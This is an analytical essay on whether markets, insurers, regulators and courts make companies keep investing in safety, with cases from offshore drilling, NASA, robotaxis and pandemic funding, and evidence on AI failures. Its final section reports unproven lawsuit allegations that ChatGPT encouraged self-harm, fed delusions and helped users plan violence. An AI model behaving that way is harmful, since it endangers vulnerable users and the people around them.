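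The law made a large difference to offshore safety. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked on oil and gas installations was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require operators to show that they had identified the main dangers on each installation and could control them. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, resisted a similar requirement in the United States, and the government did not adopt one until after the Macondo blowout. Transocean's staff concluded afterwards that the company had done a weaker risk study for the *Deepwater Horizon* than it did in countries whose regulators demanded more.

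### The two lost space shuttles

The effects of NASA's safety reforms faded even though the agency had no shareholders. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. NASA and the company that made the boosters had seen problems with these joints on earlier flights, but managers had come to regard them as an acceptable risk.

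NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned the joint. The recovery cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. The new joint worked, and NASA never lost another shuttle to that fault. NASA also moved control of the programme to its headquarters and created a safety office there. The commission that investigated the accident had wanted that office to have direct authority over safety across the agency, but NASA left each space flight centre in charge of its own safety staff.

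On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had again grown used to a warning sign. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that the pressure to launch on schedule, the safety staff's silence and the tolerance of unexpected faults had all returned.

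Money was part of the reason. After the Cold War, NASA could not get larger budgets, but it did not reduce its ambitions. The shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to pay for the space station. NASA also handed some safety oversight to contractors. It needed the shuttle to build the station, so every launch delay held up construction.

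NASA flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, which probably made these cuts easier to defend. In September 2001, one of its managers told Congress that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The investigators therefore wanted protections that would not depend on people staying frightened. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that they had no confidence that shuttles could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

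The US Navy, which has no customers either, did better with its submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one every three years outside combat. Then the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. Within 54 days the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that checks and certifies the design, materials and maintenance of the parts that keep a submarine watertight and let it recover from flooding. When the oil spill commission reviewed the programme nearly half a century later, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine.

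Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office checks that everyone complies. A manager short of money therefore cannot cut costs by accepting a less safe design. NASA's safety office was supposed to be similarly independent, but never got the authority.

### Cruise and Waymo

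On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had video of the whole event, but it told the press about the first part and left out the dragging. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented the facts. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and changed the software in all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff.

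General Motors decided to cut its 2024 spending on Cruise by about $1 billion, and at the end of that year it stopped funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only cause, but it had delayed Cruise by a year while a rival kept growing. Losing the permits was a far heavier punishment than the federal and state fines, which totaled only about $2 million.

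That rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Regulators could suspend one company's permits and leave the other's alone, so the accident did not threaten Waymo as Three Mile Island threatened other nuclear plants. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own analysis, they had been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

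Waymo also had trouble fixing a safety fault. In Austin, Texas, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but the school district recorded more violations afterwards, and Waymo announced a recall in December. The children were not Waymo's customers, and the school district provided the evidence that the first repair had failed.

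Cruise's closure probably gave surviving companies a reason to be careful, but it did not produce a better-funded safety team at Cruise. A market can become safer when a dangerous company leaves it, as long as the first accident is small enough for the rest of the world to recover.

### Preparing for the next pandemic

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, protective equipment and other preparations for the next pandemic. US agencies typically value a life at $10 million, so the plan would have been worth its cost if it prevented about 6,500 deaths.

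Congress did not fund the plan. In March 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years, and Congress did not approve that either. In 2023 the government put $5 billion toward better Covid vaccines and treatments, mostly by redirecting pandemic money Congress had already provided. In January 2025 it awarded the drug company Moderna a further $590 million to develop vaccines against pandemic influenza.

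The new administration cancelled Moderna's award within months. In March 2025 it also moved to end about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, though some states challenged this in court. In August it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind Moderna makes. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. The cuts therefore partly reflected a dispute about the technology, not only fading concern about pandemics.

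International funding also fell short. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The fund the World Bank set up for this in 2022 began with about $2 billion in total.

### What the lasting cases had in common

| | Shared fate | Regular inspection from outside the project | A payer with money at stake beforehand | Power to stop the work | Did the effort last? |
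|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Yes, the mutual insurer | Yes | Yes, for decades |
| Navy submarines | Within the Navy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for decades |
| BP | Weak | At the refineries | No | Weak offshore | In some places |
| Space shuttles | Within NASA | Weak | No | Weak | It faded within 17 years |
| Cruise | No | Limited | Its owner | Yes | The business closed |
| Pandemic preparation | Yes | No | No | No | Most of the money never came |

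In both cases where safety investment lasted, somebody outside the project inspected it regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong recently, and somebody had the power to stop the work. An insurer was not essential, since the Navy managed without one. Exposure to a common risk was not enough by itself: everybody is exposed to the next pandemic, but no small group of owners stands to lose enough to organise and pay for the preparation.

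We cannot tell from two successes which condition mattered most, particularly as the nuclear industry had all of them at once. But other cases suggest that an industry's inspection of itself needs legal backing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and the commission's chairman called the design "fundamentally flawed".

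The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to create their own version of INPO, but it expected difficulties. Nuclear utilities ran a few well-known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies were more varied, kept changing their technology, and did not want competitors to see it. AI developers resemble the oil companies in all these respects.

The commission also warned that the new body would not be credible under the control of the American Petroleum Institute, which had spent years opposing stricter safety rules. In 2011 the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. Five years later federal investigators concluded that a culture of "minimal regulatory compliance" still existed in the Gulf, as ISHN's *CSB* (2016) reported.

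## Statistical studies of safety after accidents and under financial pressure

Boeing, BP and NASA each had a second disaster, but a study of every coal mine or airline in a country also includes those that had only one accident. Such studies can still mislead in two ways.

Accidents tend to fall after a bad year even if nobody does anything about them. If 1,000 mines each have a 10% chance of an accident every year, about 100 of them will have one this year. Only about 10 of those 100 will have another next year, so their accidents will fall by 90% without any change in safety. The other 900 mines will go from no accidents to about 90. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To find out whether people learned anything from an accident, a researcher has to compare the risk afterwards with the usual risk, here 10%, rather than with the accident rate in the year it happened.

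Accident counts also measure results rather than spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies do not generally track their safety spending. One exception was a drilling company that estimated its spending on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010 at $150 million, or 7% of its total income. Most researchers have to count accidents or injuries instead. These may fall because a company spent more on safety, but also because workers were more careful, production fell, or companies were buying better equipment anyway.

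### Coal mines

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, a sample of 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and the risk was back to normal about five years after the accident.

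The risk fell far below normal and then climbed back, which looks more like people taking care for a while and then relaxing than like regression to the mean. Chance alone would have returned the risk to its normal level at once and kept it there.

The size of the effect is less certain, because fatal accidents are rare. Madsen calculated that a given mine has one about every 250 years. If the 938 accidents had all happened at mines of average risk, only seven or eight of those mines would normally have had another within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have accidents are probably larger and more dangerous than average, so the real numbers are likely to be higher. Even so, the estimate depends on a fairly small difference between the expected and actual numbers of accidents.

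Madsen's data could not show why the risk fell or why it rose again. He suspected that deaths reminded miners to follow existing procedures, which would cost the company little. He also noted that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people who were at a mine during an accident will still work there five years later.

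If the benefit lasts five years and accidents come 250 years apart, a typical mine has the benefit about 2% of the time. Mine operators would need to learn from smaller accidents to keep mines safe in between, but they seem to learn little. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year.

Mines also learned from each other's accidents. A fatal accident at one mine lowered the risk at any other American mine by about 2.5–3%. This is much smaller than the 85% reduction, but it can prevent more accidents in total because it applies to far more mines. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 3% reduction lasting one year would prevent about one of them. At a mine of average risk, the 85% reduction prevents less than a hundredth of an accident in two years.

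Market incentives may explain little of this wider improvement. The effect on other mines grew three or four years after an accident, and BYU News suggests tighter regulation was the likely reason. An effect of 2.5–3% across the industry is also hard to separate from other changes that were making mines safer.

### Rockets, and a method that finds learning in random numbers

Madsen and Vinit Desai of the University of Colorado Denver examined more than 4,600 attempts to launch satellites and spacecraft between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. The researchers estimated that after a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At that rate, a little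 over half of the lessons from a failure would remain after five years.

Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affected how well organisations learned, and that organisations learned little from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives the example of the shuttle *Atlantis*. A piece of insulation came off and damaged one of its booster rockets, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. After *Columbia* was lost to the same kind of fault, investigators recommended 29 changes.

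Some of the learning reported in studies like this one may be a product of the method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, explain that such studies usually predict whether the next attempt will fail from the numbers of past successes and failures. They tested this method on 1,000 randomly simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing whatever had happened before, so there was no learning to detect. The method still showed past failures making future failures less likely. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the method correctly found no learning less than 1% of the time.

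This happens because the number of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the number of past successes keeps rising. For any given number of past failures, the next failure comes when the number of successes is at its highest, so more successes go with a higher chance of failing. Successes therefore appear to make people careless. But successes and failures both accumulate over time, and the overall failure rate has not risen, so the method has to offset the apparent harm from successes with an apparent benefit from past failures. The false result also looks more certain than it should, because the counts drift up over time in a way that standard significance tests do not allow for.

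Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to American liver transplants, treating a death within a day of the operation as a failure. Hospitals appeared to learn from their failures, but the apparent learning was twice as large when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

They recommend a simpler test of whether recent failures predict the next result. Using records of more than 111,000 transplants, they found that a patient was about 70% *more* likely to die within a day if the hospital's previous transplant patient had done so. The estimate is imprecise, and earlier deaths among the previous ten patients made no clear difference. Hospitals did a transplant about every nine days on average, so this test covers roughly three months and could miss slower improvements, such as new training or equipment.

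Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among research that used similar methods. They did not rerun it, and they stress that other details of the study may have avoided the problem. Until someone checks, its estimates of how much organisations learn from failure deserve less trust than its sample size would otherwise justify.

### Airlines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. This study is on the same list, but the criticism applies less to it because they counted only accidents from the previous three years and gave recent ones more weight. That is close to what Bennett and Snyder recommend. The three-year count also predicted later accidents better than a count going back to 1983, which suggests that old lessons had lost much of their value.

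Airlines learned very little just from having accidents. One more accident or incident in the previous year was associated with an accident and incident rate about 1% below the average. The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and measured how evenly each airline's accidents were spread across them. An airline whose past accidents were one standard deviation more varied (a typical difference between airlines) later had 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, when the average was about 4.

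An airline executive gave them an example. His airline had two accidents within a year. A pilot crashed after deciding not to remove ice from the plane, and mechanics forgot to replace covers on another plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot and the mechanics, but the accidents were so different that it looked for something they had in common. It found that its staff were under pressure to leave on time.

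Airlines that had suffered from a particular kind of problem were less likely to suffer from it again among accidents with a single cause, but not among accidents with several causes. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that regression to the mean would have reduced repeat problems in both groups, so it probably does not explain the difference. If they are right, airlines fixed simple faults but often missed the deeper problems behind complicated ones. The market argument depends on firms fixing the causes of their failures, and this is evidence that they often fail to, even when lives are at stake and public investigators have published the causes.

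Whether airlines learned more from worse accidents depended on how varied their fleets were. Among airlines that flew few types of aircraft, those with more severe accidents had fewer accidents afterwards, but among airlines with varied fleets, they had more. Both results held when the researchers compared each airline only with its own past. The researchers had included severity mainly to rule it out as an explanation for their other findings, so this is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't support a general rule that bigger failures lead to more learning.

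The airlines with varied fleets, which were mostly the larger ones, also became safer as the whole industry gained experience, but the specialists did not. Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the total distance all airlines had flown, so the improvement could have come from better technology or new regulations as well as from lessons from other airlines' accidents. They suggest that regulators may have put more pressure on the larger airlines. A big airline can also afford a department that studies other companies' accidents.

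All these figures depend on what airlines and investigators reported. Incidents are easier to leave out than accidents, which are hard to hide. Investigators blamed fewer accidents on pilots over the period, but the researchers could not tell whether pilots were making fewer mistakes or investigators had become less willing to blame them.

### Drug makers

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, comes closer to measuring safety effort directly. It examines 146 companies that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, such as a drug that had to be withdrawn for safety reasons or that needed a prominent new warning on its label.

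UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that after an error, a company tested its drugs more, published more scientific articles about new clinical trials, and applied for significantly fewer patents. It also reports that this caution declined over time, which allowed other priorities to return and new errors to follow. Polidoro said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and on its other goals.

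This is good evidence that safety effort rises after a visible failure, because testing costs money and the fall in patent applications suggests that companies gave up some innovation to fund it. It is weaker evidence about the cause. A company may test more because it fears losing doctors and patients, because a regulator has demanded more data, or because a rejected drug needs another trial. The researchers say that the media, lobby groups and government agencies push companies towards safety, and that staff turnover, new executives, tension with investors and a long period without serious errors make companies forget it.

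That last finding is a problem for the market argument. A successful safety programme produces a long period without serious errors, which managers may take as a sign that they can spend less.

### When profits are low

If investors and managers can neglect safety in good years, they may neglect it even more when money is short. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She could not observe what they spent on safety, so she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking losses caused by an accident for its cause.

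More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with an accident rate about 7% lower, which would take it from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. Lasting differences in management quality, which might affect both profits and safety, therefore cannot fully explain the link. Rose also cites a separate study of 105 airlines with a nearly identical estimate.

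Among the smaller airlines in the sample, each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Data on less serious incidents gave a similar result, although the largest airlines reported *more* incidents when they were more profitable, which may be due more to honest reporting than to greater danger.

Several theories discussed earlier predict Rose's main finding. An airline with low profits may lack the cash for maintenance and training. It also has less future income to lose if customers leave, as in Klein and Leffler's model. If it is close to bankruptcy, it will not have to pay for all the damage it causes. Rose's data could not separate these explanations. She suggested that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut back.

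A later study by Madsen compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with their recent performance. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than before. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which profits were above or below the target. Madsen doubted that managers consciously decided to cut safety to reach a target. But an airline just short of its target has a temptation to save a little on something nobody will notice, while such savings would not be enough for an airline far below its target.

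### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw looked beyond airlines, matching injury records from US workplaces for 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These effects are larger than existing estimates of the drop in injuries after a government inspection that results in a fine.

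Debt might not be the cause. Factories with heavy machinery, for example, are dangerous and can also borrow easily, because lenders accept the machines as security. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared those companies' workplaces with similar ones that the events had not affected.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
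|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% lower with more cash | The companies may have differed in unseen ways |
| The credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt to repay within a year | 11.9% higher with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in the price of oil | Oil companies, counting only their other businesses | 8.4% lower with more cash | Only 19 oil companies |

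The percentages are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is very large, at about 15% of a company's assets. The researchers also had to estimate how much cash companies gained or lost from each event. No single test is conclusive, but an alternative explanation would have to account for all three. The researchers compared companies by debt in the tax and oil tests, and found a stronger effect among those with more debt.

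Companies seem to cut safety when cash is short even though injuries are expensive for them. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, and from this they estimated that each injury costs the owners about $99,000. Workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and injuries interrupt production. (Poor management could also cause both injuries and a low share price, so the true cost may be smaller.)

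They also cite an estimate that workplace injuries and illnesses cost the United States $250 billion a year, or roughly $71,000 for each of about 3.5 million cases. If both figures are roughly right, employers already bear much of the cost of injuring their own workers, and the externality is small. Employers would still spend too little on safety in a bad year, because that spending takes years to pay off and their other bills are due sooner. A company may therefore cut safety measures that would have made it money in the long run.

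When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more control over its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the cost-cutting those lenders demand makes workplaces less safe for ordinary employees.

### When business is booming

A rich company is not necessarily a safe one. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules both increased substantially at American metal mines. World prices change for reasons unrelated to safety at a particular mine, so the study could treat the changes almost as an experiment.

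A high price for a mine's output gives the mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. To separate the two effects, the study looked at events that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable. These events reduced injuries. In a price boom, the cost of stopping work outweighed the benefit of having more cash.

This distinction matters for AI companies because safety can require time as well as money. A boom may help a developer pay for more safety researchers while making it more reluctant to delay a release until they finish their work. A growing safety budget would then be a poor measure of how careful the company is.

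## Whether investors, courts and insurers make failures costly

Mines and drug companies took more care for a while after a serious failure, but the studies could seldom show why. If the market was the reason, the failure must have cost the company money. Share prices are one way to measure that cost, because they depend on what investors expect the company to earn.

An event study measures how far a company's share price moved when news broke, beyond what the market's movement explains. Suppose a $50 billion company's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day newspapers report a dangerous fault in its product, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 3%. Without the news the shares would probably have risen 0.6%, so the "abnormal return" is −3.6%, and the fault has cost the owners about $1.8 billion.

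That figure is investors' guess at everything the fault will cost the company. If repairs, fines and damages come to $1.5 billion, the remaining $0.3 billion is the reputational penalty. This is the only part that comes from the market itself, and the company loses it because customers, workers and lenders now trust it less.

The $1.8 billion excludes losses to third parties unless someone makes the company pay for them. A researcher quoted in Food Safety News' *Study Five Major Factors Impact Economic Costs of Meat Poultry Recalls* (2015) similarly said that share prices reflect what a recall of contaminated meat costs the firm, but not the illnesses among the public.

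### Recalls, crashes and pollution

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that recalls cost shareholders more than the direct expense of the recall. Competitors' shares fell too, possibly because recalls made buyers suspicious of the whole industry. The paper became the standard evidence that investors severely punish companies for dangerous products. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in its data on car recalls and found little sign that the car makers or their competitors had lost anything.

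Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they cannot insure against passengers staying away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little or no drop in demand following crashes that happened before the US government deregulated fares and routes, and only weak signs of a drop following later ones. The airlines' shares fell, but by very little compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss in share value as $4.5 million. Even adjusted for inflation, that is not much more than the $10 million at which US agencies now value one life, and a crash can kill hundreds of people.

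Aircraft makers lost more, though still little compared with the damage. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated their average loss at $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of it. This makes sense if airlines, as professional buyers, pay more attention to a structural fault than passengers pay to an airline's record.

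Pollution is a better guide to what happens when a company harms outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' market value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs that followed. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and could document the fines for 148. Share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which suggests that investors expected companies to pay the penalties and then carry on much as before.

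In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced this result and then repeated the study with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases than in the original ones, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average.

Companies that deceive their own investors fare much worse. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* estimates that when a company publishes false accounts, the damage to its reputation costs it more than 7.5 times as much as the legal penalty. The lenders and shareholders it misled can demand better terms or take their money elsewhere, while a fisherman downstream of a factory can't put that kind of pressure on it.

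These results mean that companies that pollute are punished almost entirely by the law. Wehrly explains in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that the expected penalty for an offence should equal the harm it does to society, so legal penalties have to be larger when reputational ones are small. They also have to allow for offenders who escape. If the authorities catch one polluter in four, a fine equal to the damage gives a company only a quarter of the incentive it should have.

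### Data breaches

Data breaches resemble many AI failures because they involve software and the victims are often customers who cannot see the weakness in advance. For years, event studies found that such incidents cost companies a little under 1% of their value. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found a similar average fall of about 0.9% over three days, based on 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022.

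Maréchal and colleagues then showed that the fall could easily be due to chance. Ordinary tests treat each incident as independent evidence, but hacked companies tend to be similar, so their shares often move together. Share prices also swing more widely than usual around an incident. Once they allowed for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically significant.

The exception was data breaches, where attackers get hold of stored information, which cost companies about 1.3%. The average loss was $1.9 billion but the median was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers tested 11 kinds of incident, since chance alone would produce about one apparent effect at the loosest standard they used. But the effect is probably real, because it passed a stricter standard under their second method,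 and a 2003 study had also found losses only when intruders reached confidential data.

A loss of 1.3% may be too small to change firms' behaviour much. Maréchal and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost to the organisation was $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on computer security in a year. With costs like these, spending modestly on security may be in a firm's own interest, though the customers whose data it loses would probably prefer it to spend more.

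Investors can also reward repairs. In another cited study, ransomware attacks on municipalities had no immediate effect on their borrowing costs. Over the next two years, however, the municipalities spent more on information technology and their borrowing costs gradually fell. The study's researchers think lenders noticed the lower risk.

### AI failures and share prices

The best-known share-price drop after an AI failure came in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, quickly lost more than $100 billion in market value. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) says only that the fall coincided with growing criticism of Alphabet's technical readiness in AI. Microsoft had presented a competing search product the day before, so investors may have worried more that Google was late than that it was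 careless, and a company that drew that lesson would try to develop AI faster.

The same paper also describes a failure that cost Air Canada little money. The airline had to refund a customer US$482 after its chatbot gave wrong advice about a fare, a case similar to Tsoy's example of the travel agencies. The paper suggests that the airline also lost credibility, but that is harder to measure than the refund.

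*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI failures at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, and they fell further at smaller companies and in more recent years. The largest falls followed failures of accuracy, then safety, privacy and fairness. The theory of externalities predicts roughly this order, since inaccuracy mostly hurts a company's customers, while unfairness mostly hurts other people.

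Another study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), reports an average loss of 21%, but it covers only five American firms, so one company in unrelated trouble could account for much of the average. The evidence that AI failures directly cost banks money is better. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that banks investing more in AI had higher operating losses for their size, through fraud by outsiders, disputes with clients and system failures. The effect was stronger at banks that managed their risks badly, which gives banks a reason to manage them well.

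Investors might also penalize careless companies before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies' shares around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over about two weeks, shares of companies with low ratings for environmental, social and governance standards did 4 percentage points worse than those of companies with high ratings. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for protecting private data mattered most.

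The researchers left out technology firms, so the study covers companies that use AI and doesn't show that investors watch the ones that develop it. It also measures every company over the same two weeks, when other news could have hurt the low-rated ones. Coincidence is less likely because Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern a year later, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Yet among companies exposed to AI, an investor who bet on the low-rated ones against the high-rated ones would have gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024. The researchers interpret this as a reward for bearing extra risk, but it could also mean that investors were too pessimistic at first.

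AI news is hard to study in this way because it affects so many companies at once. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses bad news about the chip maker Intel that lifts its rival AMD. AMD's gain raises an index of chip companies that includes it, so comparing Intel with that index exaggerates Intel's loss. If one developer's failure instead frightens investors away from the whole industry, the index falls too, and the comparison understates the developer's loss.

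### The harms that companies tell investors about

Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about any risk a reasonable investor would think important, so their filings show which AI harms they expect to cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. It checked whether each company mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

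| Type of incident | Share whose type of risk the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as false answers and security holes | 67% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 58% |
| Discrimination, privacy, toxic content, lost jobs and unsafe use | 36–45%, depending on the type |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 2% |

Fraud is a useful case because it usually involves someone misusing a company's system. When criminals run Facebook ads with faked videos, the victims bear the loss, and American law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post.

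Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure. Companies may simply be copying out long lists of risks, which would match some incidents by chance. But when the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, 29% of the harms to society matched. Companies seem to leave these risks out because they don't expect to pay for them, although the study observed only what they disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

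Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of cases in which companies never mentioned the relevant type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The exception was harms to society, which companies have left unmentioned in 96% of cases since 2024. Only about 1% of incidents led companies to add anything specific to the incident to their filings. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not filing such reports.

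Disclosure can affect safety as well as share prices. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries fell at American mines after their owners had to report safety records in financial filings. AI companies face no equivalent rule, and the changes that followed AI incidents came from other kinds of pressure. Facebook, for example, shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

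### The cases against OpenAI

If the law must provide most of the incentive to avoid harming outsiders, it matters which harms courts can hold companies liable for. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of building a product it knew was unsafe and marketing it as reliable and suitable for children. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, and that threat could influence him even though OpenAI can easily afford a fine.

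In its lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman, Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, so the penalty could reach $1 billion if a court counted 100,000 violations. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes the case as unusual because it treats a chatbot as both a defective product and a public nuisance. A public nuisance endangers the community in general, so this claim does not depend on anyone having bought the product.

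Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) says they allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence, including mass shootings. They want damages, penalties and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. OpenAI told reporters that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

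OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. According to Geo News, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence, and some say it helped users plan mass shootings. The victims of this violence need not be users. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes the case of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate says ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

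The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The states rely heavily on consumer protection law, which mainly forbids companies from misleading their customers. A developer can comply by making its product safer, but also by promising less. Private plaintiffs have sued for negligence, wrongful death and product liability, arguing that OpenAI released a model that was not safe enough. Both kinds of lawsuit are easiest to win when there is an identifiable victim and a record of the conversation. They are much harder to win when a model slowly makes public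 debate worse, or when nobody can tell which company's model a criminal used. Many of the victims in these cases are OpenAI's own users, whom the market should already protect best.

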